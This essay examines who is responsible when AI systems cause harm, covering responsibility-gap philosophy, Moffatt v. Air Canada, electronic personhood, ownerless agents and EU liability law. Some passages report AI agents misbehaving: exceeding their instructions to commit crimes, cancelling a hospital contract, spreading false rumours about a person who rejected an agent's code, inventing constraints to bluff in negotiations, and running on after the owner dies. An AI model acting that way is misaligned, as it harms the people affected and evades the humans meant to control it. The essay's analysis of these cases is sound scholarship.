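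The Undark essay recommends that every agent have a publicly named human owner who remains answerable even if the agent exceeds its limits. It also recommends giving that owner an absolute right to pause or disable the agent. Either measure alone would have left some of the harm in place, even if it had worked perfectly. The wholesaler could have used the right to pause to stop its agent within seconds of noticing the problem, but the hospital would still have had to bear the cost. Naming an owner would have let the hospital know whom to sue but would not have stopped the agent from cancelling more contracts.

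Liability is a more difficult case because it might both compensate victims and improve control. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, works through a hypothetical case under negligence, where the victim has to show that someone was careless, and under strict liability, where a company pays whether or not it was careless. Strict liability would help the hospital even if nobody could have foreseen the shortage. It would improve control only if the developer or the wholesaler could have reduced the risk by spending more on safeguards. If no one knows how to make an agent reliably stop when told, making companies pay claims won't make their agents easier to stop.

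## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody we could fairly blame. If they are right, a developer that denies responsibility may be telling the truth. What looks like abdication would then be a by-product of losing control, and there would be less reason to treat the two as separate risks.

### Matthias on machines that learn

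In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. We hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it has a flaw. Matthias thinks this division depends on who controls the machine. An operating manual tells the operator how the device will respond to her actions, so a manufacturer that supplies one also hands over control. Everyday objects come with unwritten manuals. If a man burns down his house with a candle, we blame only him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects candles to explode.

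Sometimes neither of them is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control for anyone to blame him, so society bears the loss.

Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself. It films each stretch of ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on information it had gathered on Mars, which was never in the program. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

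He argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. He also argues that for more and more of what learning machines do, neither their makers nor their operators have such control. He concludes that nobody is responsible for these actions, and that it would be unjust to pretend otherwise.

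People could avoid the gap by not using learning machines. Matthias considers this unrealistic, because no program that a person could fully check can handle tasks as complex as traffic control and medical diagnosis, and most people would not accept leaving those tasks undone. He therefore thinks that people have to find a way to deal with the gap, both morally and legally.

### How programmers lose control by degrees

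In conventional programming, people write every instruction, so any error is theirs and they can find it. Matthias describes four kinds of learning system to show how this changes.

Symbolic systems store knowledge as explicit facts and rules, such as an expert system's rules for diagnosing faults in a motor. Programmers may not know in what order the system will apply its rules, but they can read them and correct a wrong one, so there is hardly a gap in responsibility.

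Neural networks store what they have learned as a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the strength of the connections between simple units. People can't read these numbers the way they read a rule, so to find out what a network has learned, they have to give it test cases and look at the results.

Matthias puts reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in the same category. His example is the software for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and it should learn to stop the week after. It can learn this only by trying things, some of which will turn out badly, so the designer has to permit errors. If a lift leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and he misses an expensive meeting, Matthias thinks we cannot justly blame the manufacturer.

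Genetic algorithms start with many random solutions to a problem, for example sequences of left and right turns through a maze. They discard the sequences that keep hitting walls and recombine the others. The designer at least decides what the symbols in a sequence mean. In genetic programming, the program itself evolves, so the designer did not write the code that runs and may be unable to check it.

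Autonomous agents, which can be robots or software, also distance designers from their product. An agent acts where its designer cannot see it, and the designer may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

A system may involve only some of these ways of losing control. Large language models are neural networks, so Matthias's point about unreadable weights still largely applies to them, although researchers have learned to interpret some of what goes on inside. His point about learning during use applies less well, because developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it. They can therefore test the same model that their customers will use, whereas the lift manufacturer can't test what its software will have learned after a year of use.

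Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, nevertheless applies the argument to today's AI agents. In one of his scenarios, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime through people it hires on an online job platform. These workers may not know that they are taking part in a crime. The user never asked for one, and the developer could not predict it. A court might therefore find that nobody had criminal intent. Krook would still make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

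### Sparrow's war crime

The best-known case in this debate comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An AI-controlled aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for what it did, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would immediately face war crimes charges. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when a machine does it.

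He first considers the programmers. We could fairly blame them if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

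Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for existing weapons, but thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the weapon's actions without determining them. He thinks punishing the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

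The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a being can be morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment must involve suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that would make us think we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot that could suffer in that way would be a moral person. The reason for building it was to spare soldiers' lives, but sending it to war would still put a moral person at risk.

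Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but don't understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but he thinks armies will eventually drop the requirement. Air combat may leave less time than a person needs to decide, and an enemy can disrupt the link between the operator and the weapon.

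He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. In a just war, someone must be responsible for the people who die. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them and why.

This conclusion makes it hard to use the gap as an excuse. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon because nobody could answer for its killings, then a general who deploys it anyway has done something wrong, and we can blame him for that decision even if we can't blame him for the bombing.

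Sparrow's treatment of the commander also rests on an unclear idea of autonomy. Autonomy has to mean more than unpredictability, because artillery is also unpredictable and Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible for its use. He says that an autonomous weapon "could" attack other targets in some deeper sense, which he admits "must remain somewhat mysterious". If he means the kind of choice that people make, the weapon itself seems open to blame. The responsibility gap exists only if a machine has enough choice to free the officer from blame but not enough to deserve blame itself, and Sparrow's main evidence that this is possible is the case of child soldiers.

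But *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion. If an officer gives a child a weapon and the child kills civilians, few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer, who knew that such things might happen and that he could not control them. This reading of the example seems more natural than Sparrow's.

### Tracing blame to the decision to release

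The officer's case is like the epileptic driver's, because in both we can trace the harm to an earlier decision to take a risk. By the same reasoning, the people in Matthias's examples who release a machine they cannot predict are responsible for releasing it.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) extends tracing to harm that nobody expected. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots to help elderly residents stand up. The makers designed the robots with help from physical therapists, and the robots adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. A resident named Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination causes the robot to wrench his shoulders and wrists, leaving him in severe pain.

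Porter accepts that the people behind such a system may lack control and knowledge when it does harm. She still attributes the harm to them because they delegated the task, either by putting the system to work or by designing and approving it for that purpose. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk. In Tom's case, the robots spare staff exhausting work and help residents get up, which may well have been worth a small risk. So perhaps nobody deserves blame, but Tom's injury is still attributable to both the manager and the manufacturer.

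The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replies to Sparrow that the commander does have control. She decides whether to send the weapon into battle, which gives her control over whether it harms anyone, even if she does not pick the target. On his view, superiors can be responsible because they are in command. This is convincing for an officer who decides when and where a weapon flies, but it fits developers less well, since they don't usually command the agents that their customers run.

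*Responsibility Before Freedom* makes a related proposal about users. It proposes that people may act freely only if they recognise that others have the same right and are themselves open to blame for violating it. Machines don't meet this condition, so a machine that acts autonomously does so under a right lent by its user. This explains why the wholesaler in the hospital case could not treat the cancellation as somebody else's act, but it doesn't explain the developer's part.

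Matthias anticipated the argument that a manufacturer is responsible because it decided to sell the machine. In a footnote, he grants that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what a particular lift does. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He also thinks statistical knowledge doesn't help in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular one will.

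A known failure rate seems useful even when a developer can't predict which agents will fail. Suppose a developer plans to supply an agent to 10,000 firms, and its tests suggest that one agent in a thousand will do something seriously harmful within a year. The developer can't tell which firms will suffer, but it should expect about ten cases, and it needs that estimate to decide whether to release the agent. The epileptic driver also had to decide using only a probability.

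Matthias is right, however, that responsibility for a risky decision is not the same as responsibility for the act that follows. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, a gap arises when leading theories assign less responsibility than strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. By that standard, tracing may not close the gap in Sparrow's case. A person who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers would be guilty of murder. An officer who sent out an unreliable weapon would be guilty of recklessness, and an officer who had good reason to trust the weapon might be guilty of nothing. But this difference doesn't seem unjust, because no one in the story wanted to kill surrendering soldiers, and convicting the officer of murder would punish her for an intention she never had.

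### Gaps as the result of human choices

Deborah Johnson, who denied that computers are moral agents, objects to the idea that technology could produce a responsibility gap by itself. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), she argues that people would have to make two separate decisions to create one. They would have to build and accept machines that nobody can understand or control, and also accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. Making the first decision doesn't force them to make the second.

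Earlier critics had pointed out that people are sometimes responsible for outcomes they can't control. Matteo Santoro and colleagues mentioned strict liability, and Michael Nagenborg and colleagues argued that engineers have a professional responsibility for dangerous products. Johnson adds that uncontrollable machines are not inevitable, because funders, regulators, companies and the public all influence which technologies get built. She worries that philosophers who present the gap as inevitable will make people comfortable with it and draw attention away from designs that keep humans responsible.

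In 2014 she could cite a United States Department of Defense report suggesting that military robots would do more to support human decisions and act less on their own. Companies have since built much more autonomous agents. That doesn't refute her, because she predicted only that people would make the choice, not that they would choose well.

A harder objection is that Matthias claimed it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, not that it would be impossible. Societies have held scapegoats responsible, so the fact that a society could adopt such a practice doesn't make it just. Johnson's partial answer is that the responsibility at issue is mainly accountability. The lift manufacturer can owe the executive an explanation even if it doesn't deserve blame. Her main reason for keeping humans responsible is that it puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe, and that reason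 doesn't depend on anyone's guilt either. Matthias's objection to blaming people still stands unless tracing can answer it.

Trystan Goetze's "moral entanglement" covers some of the same ground without appealing to social practices. Goetze argues that computing professionals are morally required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm, because they are so closely connected to those systems. Sparrow used the example of parents to argue that makers are not to blame for what their creations do later. He may be right, but parents often owe something even when they are not to blame, as when they apologise and pay for what a small child has broken.

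This account of what the makers of Tom's robot should do is attractive, but it is less clear that it works for large companies. An engineer may feel personally connected to a system she spent years on, but by the time it harms someone she may have changed jobs, and her former employer may not feel anything.

### Whether a gap would matter

Several philosophers think Matthias and Sparrow had no reason to worry. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of entity. That may describe how people will react, but they might still hold a convenient party responsible rather than the right one. Peter Königs asks what would be so bad about a gap if there were one.

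*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the most concrete version of this doubt. Blame and punishment are supposed to prevent further wrongs and affirm the worth of the victim, but there are other ways to do both. If an algorithm ignores all cover letters from women, a programmer can fix it without anyone being punished. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, a funeral can honour him.

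Both suggestions are a bit hasty. Someone has to want to repair the algorithm, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to make their systems safe. A funeral honours the dead but doesn't give the family an explanation of the death, which Sparrow thought we owed even to our enemies. Victims may also be left with nobody to direct their anger at. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing the philosopher John Danaher, note that this can strengthen the desire for a scapegoat.

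Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option does serious wrong to someone, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years. If a machine decides instead, Danaher thinks the gap may be a relief as well as a loss.

That is plausible for a doctor at a bedside. But people still have to choose the rule the machine uses to pick a patient, so part of the burden moves to them. And Danaher's argument doesn't help companies whose machines make choices that are not tragic. The agent in the hospital case did not have to weigh one patient against another, because it could have cancelled something other than the dialysis contract.

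### Four gaps, and which one is abdication

The trouble is partly that "responsibility" has too many meanings. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) recommends a more varied moral vocabulary for this reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci keep the word but distinguish four responsibility gaps, which the hospital case can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital case |
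|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | A person who deserves blame for wrongdoing | Everyone involved can truthfully say that they neither intended the cancellation nor could have expected it. |
| **Moral accountability** | People who can explain their reasons and actions to each other | The manager cannot tell the hospital why the agent chose its contract. |
| **Public accountability** | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A health authority uses the same private software and cannot tell patients why it ended a service. |
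| **Active responsibility** | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The developer never asks what sort of contracts its customers have. |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree with Matthias and Sparrow that culpability gaps can occur, but they deny that learning machines created them. A road crash may involve a driver, a car maker, two software companies, several public agencies and data from thousands of other drivers, and each party may have a reasonable excuse. Large bureaucracies could produce similar results before learning machines existed.

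They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for presenting the gap as intractable, and those who dismiss it "deflationists". They think both sides pay too little attention to the other gaps. They are also wary of purely technical or legal remedies. An algorithm that can produce explanations doesn't give its engineers a reason to care about the answers, and a law that makes companies pay won't by itself change how people in those companies think about their work.

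A culpability gap is nearly the opposite of abdication, because the people involved have a good excuse, whereas a company that abdicates responsibility has a duty and fails to fulfil it. Of the four gaps Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, the gap in active responsibility is the closest match, because it concerns the duty to prevent harm. But a company that knows exactly why its system failed and refuses to tell anyone has also abdicated a duty, the duty to explain, and they would describe that as a failure of accountability. None of the four gaps quite covers a company that admits everything but won't pay.

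A developer that neglected to test its agent may say that nobody could have known what the agent would do, using a supposed culpability gap to hide a gap in active responsibility. If no amount of testing would have revealed the problem, the developer may be blameless for the resulting harm, but it still has to justify releasing something it could not test.

### Control gaps

In 2023 Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued that there is no responsibility gap and proposed speaking of control gaps instead. If the people behind a machine took enough care, the harm it causes may be nobody's fault, in which case no blame is missing. If they did not take enough care, we can blame them indirectly, for how they designed, built or regulated the machine.

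Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, even call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. If nobody meets the conditions for blame, it is hard to say in what sense somebody ought to be to blame. One could reply that a gap is only a conflict between a theory and people's intuitions, which is not a contradiction. But then the right response might be to distrust the intuitions.

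Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a control gap as a discrepancy between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should possess or emulate. Sparrow's aircraft had enough causal control to find and destroy a column of soldiers, but it lacked the moral control that would have made it hold its fire when they surrendered. They list four ways of closing such gaps: making artificial agents into moral agents, giving people meaningful control over them, safety engineering, and social control. Nobody knows how to do the first, so for now closing the gaps depends on the other three.

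A control gap concerns how well a machine governs its own behaviour, whereas loss of control concerns how well people govern the machine. The wholesaler's agent had a control gap because it could cancel any contract but took no account of patients, yet the wholesaler could still have stopped it at once. Conversely, an agent might treat everyone well for years even though nobody could switch it off.

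*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a different repair, splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". As the first term suggests, part of the problem is a lack of knowledge. The Cambridge handbook chapter illustrates this with a man who steps in chewing gum. Somebody dropped it and is to blame, but he will never find out who. Some supposed responsibility gaps may be like this, especially when a company keeps its records private.

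Even if control gaps are the real problem, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's own proposal suggests a second risk, that people will abdicate their responsibility for closing them. They introduce a "duty of moral control", and since today's machines cannot owe anyone anything, that duty must fall on people, who can fulfil or neglect it. A developer that finds a control gap in its agent and spends a year trying to close it has not abdicated responsibility, even if it fails, provided it doesn't sell the agent in the meantime. A developer that finds the same gap, says nothing and releases the agent has abdicated responsibility, although the two agents are equally bad.

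Competition and the usefulness of the machines make the second course tempting. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand describe a paradox in which people use technology to control more of the world and thereby create risks they can hardly control. Matthias's lift manufacturer is a small example, since it gives up control over individual lifts to shorten the average wait.

But the manufacturer knew this when it chose the method. Matthias stresses that reinforcement learning cannot do without errors, so its designers can't claim to be surprised by them. They might not be to blame for the particular error that stranded the executive, but they were obliged to ask beforehand how bad an error could be, to limit what the software could do, and to make sure that somebody could switch it off. Losing control may weaken the grounds for blaming someone afterward, but it does not cancel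 the earlier duty to keep control. In Sparrow's story, people no longer controlled the aircraft when it dropped its bombs, but the army that sent it could still have accepted responsibility, though Sparrow doesn't say whether anyone did.

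## Air Canada's chatbot and the proposal to make machines legal persons

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that nobody could control when they did harm. Companies can also deny responsibility for much simpler software, as Air Canada did in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. Its defence resembled the European Parliament's suggestion several years earlier that some machines could be made legal persons, responsible for the damage they cause.

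### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the site told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider such requests after the journey.

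Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions and applied for a refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months, and in February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but no refund, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal in British Columbia.

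Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was still only part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

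The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, and the airline may not have meant to claim that its chatbot was a legal person. Its written response denied all of Moffatt's allegations in boilerplate, so this argument may have been another routine denial that nobody had thought through. The argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

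Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline replied that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada also cited the terms of its tariff but did not supply them, so that defence failed too.

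He awarded $650.88 in damages, in Canadian dollars, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (His sums contain two slips of ten dollars, both at Moffatt's expense. From the fares and taxes he lists, the damages should have been $670.88.)

The ruling is a weak precedent. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, a law firm's summary of similar disputes, describes the tribunal as an online body that resolves certain claims worth up to $5,000. Its decisions don't bind the courts, and Rivers decided this case on paper, without a hearing.

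We also can't conclude much about learning machines from the case, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it used. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that many chatbots only match keywords and fill in templates. Moffatt's conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If this chatbot worked from templates, somebody had probably written the wrong answer into it, and the case would not involve what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

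The case is useful because the airline had so little excuse. The chatbot did not resist control, and Air Canada could correct it or take it offline at any time. The airline even accepted part of its responsibility when its employee admitted the mistake and promised to look into it. It refused only to pay for the harm already done. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who behaved better in a similar position. When his software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

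### A program as its user's instrument

Rivers reached his conclusion without a theory of what a computer program is. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, contains one. It has no force in British Columbia, but it would have led to the same result.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires both the agent and the principal to be persons, meaning that they can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A company qualifies, but a program doesn't. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell) quotes the Restatement's description of computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Animals fall into the same category. If a robber threatens a shopkeeper with a dog, the dog may count as a dangerous weapon under armed robbery law, but not as an accomplice.

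In ordinary speech both Moffatt and Air Canada used the chatbot, but the rule applies to whoever uses a program to deal with other people, which here means Air Canada, the deployer. A company that hires a human contractor can sometimes argue that he worked independently or exceeded his authority, and the customer can then sue the contractor. A program is an instrument, so a company that uses one has no other party on its side of the transaction to blame. American statutes on electronic contracts rest on similar reasoning. Under them, a contract can be valid even if software made it and no human reviewed it, because the company decided to use the software for that purpose.

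So when lawyers call a program an instrument, they make it harder for the deployer to escape responsibility. But the rule doesn't make the developer liable. If an outside supplier had built Air Canada's chatbot, the rule would have given Moffatt no claim against that supplier. In the hospital case, it would make the cancellation the wholesaler's own act but would not settle whether the company that trained the agent owed anyone anything.

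Some lawyers think the rule is out of date. Powell notes that the Restatement describes programs as they are "at present", and argues that its drafters had in mind software that follows fixed instructions in a predictable setting. He would treat systems as persons for the purposes of agency law if they can plan and respond to unexpected events. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of Kolt's article, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law, but also cites scholars who disagree. It suggests that agency might be a matter of degree, and that the case for applying agency law is stronger for more autonomous systems.

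Desai and Riedl, a lawyer and a computer scientist, resist this. They regard AI agents as fundamentally software, and they worry that describing them as representatives in the human sense helps people who want to claim that software has become conscious. An employer can control a human agent by threatening to dismiss him, while engineers can restrict what software can do through the interfaces that connect it to other systems. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, such as disloyalty to the user or actions beyond the agent's authority.

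Their approach seems sensible for deciding how to build an agent, but a court still has to decide who pays when the restrictions fail. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts ask whether the person used the system purely as a tool, the two planned together, or the system drifted on its own. Yao would keep the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings for the first kind of case. This proposal leaves more room to hold the developer responsible than the instrument rule does, although many users will find it hard to prove which of the three happened.

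### Electronic persons

Air Canada's defence would have made sense if the chatbot had been a legal person with its own debts. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots "the status of electronic persons", which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was the most controversial of several options the resolution listed for handling damage caused by robots, which also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

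The Parliament's non-binding resolution asked the Commission to study legal personhood for robots as a long-term option, and said that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Critics who treat this as a plan to give robots human rights misread it. Legal personhood also does not imply moral agency, since a company can own a warehouse and owe money without having a mind. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes natural persons, such as human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they are, from fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates.

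In an open letter of April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields urged the Commission to reject the idea. They said it was possible to establish who was liable for damage by autonomous robots, and that the proposal overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also argued that a robot's legal status couldn't be modelled on that of a natural person, because the robot would then acquire human rights, or on that of a company, because a company has people behind it who represent and direct it.

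Joanna Bryson, who had argued in 2010 that robots are tools, examined the same question with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but objected that people would use such a machine to shield themselves from liability. A manufacturer or owner could arrange for the machine to owe the damages, and a victim who won in court might face a defendant that had no money and that no court could imprison or shame.

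Suppose the wholesaler in the hospital case could register its agent as an electronic person and give it $50,000. The agent cancels the contract, and the hospital and the injured patient together lose $900,000. If only the agent is liable, they recover $50,000 and bear the other $850,000, while the wholesaler keeps whatever the agent saved it. A legislature could prevent this by making the wholesaler liable for the rest, but then the electronic person would be no more than a small fund, which an insurance policy could provide more simply.

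A defender of electronic persons could reply that companies already work this way. Shareholders risk only what they invested, and most countries accept that some creditors will go unpaid because the arrangement encourages investment. This is a fair point, and it means the proposal's merits depend largely on how much money an electronic person would have to hold. But directors have a reason to run a company well because they can lose their jobs or go to prison if they run it badly, while a program has nothing comparable to lose.

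Something close to an electronic person may already be possible in the United States. Gervais and Nay write in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that in several states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Powell describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's proposal for setting up such a company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, and software would control it. State legislatures could prevent this by amending their statutes.

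### Machines without owners

The liability shield is a problem when there is somebody for it to protect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that have no owner, or whose owner nobody can identify. In a hypothetical case, a system earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The victim can find no responsible person.

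Leibo and his co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, base their proposal on maritime law, which has long dealt with owners who are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest a ship, hear a claim against it and, if no owner comes forward to settle, sell the ship to pay the claim. They suggest that courts might similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its core software. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so an agent could face penalties without having the right to vote. It would also need a stable address, such as an entry in a register, so that a court could find it.

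Alexander and her co-authors read the maritime cases differently. American courts have heard claims against 422 casks of wine and against a shipment of powders for curing drunkenness, but nobody thought the wine had legal duties. Such a lawsuit lets a court decide who gets the property when its owner is absent or unknown. On this reading, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person. Alexander and her co-authors do not oppose personhood for machines in general, and they expect that treating some future systems as objects will make the law incoherent. But they report that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has addressed the question.

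Arresting software would also be less effective than arresting a ship. A ship is valuable and there is only one of it, so an owner who wants it back has to deal with the court. But the owner of an AI agent can copy it almost for free. If a court in Rotterdam arrests one copy, the owner can start another somewhere else that afternoon. Seizing the agent's money would still be a penalty if the money were held where a court could reach it.

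The proposal seems strongest as a last resort for victims who would otherwise get nothing. But the rule would have to make courts search hard for an owner first, or it would reward people for hiding. If a system outlives its owner, somebody designed it to pay its own bills and gave it no end date. A regulator could ban that design or require a deposit before anyone launched such a system.

### Two ways to attribute conduct without personhood

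Other lawyers want courts to take seriously what AI agents do without treating them as persons. Gervais and Nay call an AI system a "phantom agent" because its actions have legal effects even though it cannot bear legal responsibility. They separate whether a system is a person from whose conduct its actions count as. They answer no to the first question and attribute the system's actions to the people and companies behind it. A further question is how to manage the risk, for example through insurance.

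To do this, they ask courts to consider whether the system chose its own means, whether it kept pursuing a goal after setbacks, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how opaque it is, and how risky its setting is. A court could treat an action as intentional to compensate a victim but not to convict anyone of a crime.

Gervais and Nay's experiments suggest why a company might need such a rule. In 100 simulated negotiations between AI agents, the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, though nobody had told them to bluff. Agency law generally holds a principal responsible for false statements that a human agent makes within his authority, and Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to AI agents. They argue that a company that delegates more discretion should bear more of the risk. The experiments are only an illustration, however,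 because they took place in controlled conditions and Gervais and Nay left much of the design and initial evaluation to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Gebru and her co-authors at DAIR might object that talk of machine intentions will distract judges just as it distracts newspaper readers. Gervais and Nay see a greater danger in the law ignoring what the system did, because each person involved could then use the system's autonomy as an excuse. They also reject legal personhood for machines, partly because it would shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control. Their scheme would have worked well against Air Canada, which was the only company in the case. It is less helpful where several companies contributed, because Gervais and Nay say responsibility should follow each party's role but don't explain how to weigh the roles.

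Weinstock and his colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who compare AI systems to dogs with owners, also begin by looking for a human who can pay. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock classes Air Canada's chatbot as a Pomeranian and the AI systems that armies use as pit bulls.

Weinstock's example of a fox, a fairly harmless system without an owner, is an AI agent that tried to contribute code to an open-source project. When a human on the project rejected the code, the agent spread false rumours about that person. A wolf would be an agent that emptied people's cryptocurrency wallets. He also worries about strays, agents that somebody set running for a task long ago and forgot.

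The comparison is harder to apply to foxes and wolves, because a real wolf has no owner, whereas somebody presumably started the agent that spread the rumours. An unknown owner is an easier problem to fix than the lack of one. Weinstock proposes digital collars that identify an agent's owner, so that a website such as a bank's could turn away agents without collars. This would not help with agents that avoid such websites, but it would give people who want their agents to do business a reason to register them.

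Weinstock suggests something like incorporation for systems that nobody can trace to a human, which is close to what Leibo and his co-authors propose. According to Harvard Magazine, he also proposes industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds. These could pay victims without anyone having to decide whether a program is a person.

Gervais and Nay partly accept the comparison with animals. The law has long made keepers pay for harm by animals they know to be dangerous, regardless of what the animal intended. But a dog has no obvious equivalent of a developer, except perhaps its breeder. Companies choose an AI system's objectives and architecture, so a victim may have a claim against the system's maker as well as its keeper.

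### What Europe did instead

The European Union never created electronic persons. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the usual requirement of fault but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output. The member states and the Parliament did not agree on the proposal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. Each country's own law therefore still largely governs claims that depend on fault.

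The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, courts traditionally regarded software as information or a service, but plaintiffs have begun to bring product claims against chatbot makers. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

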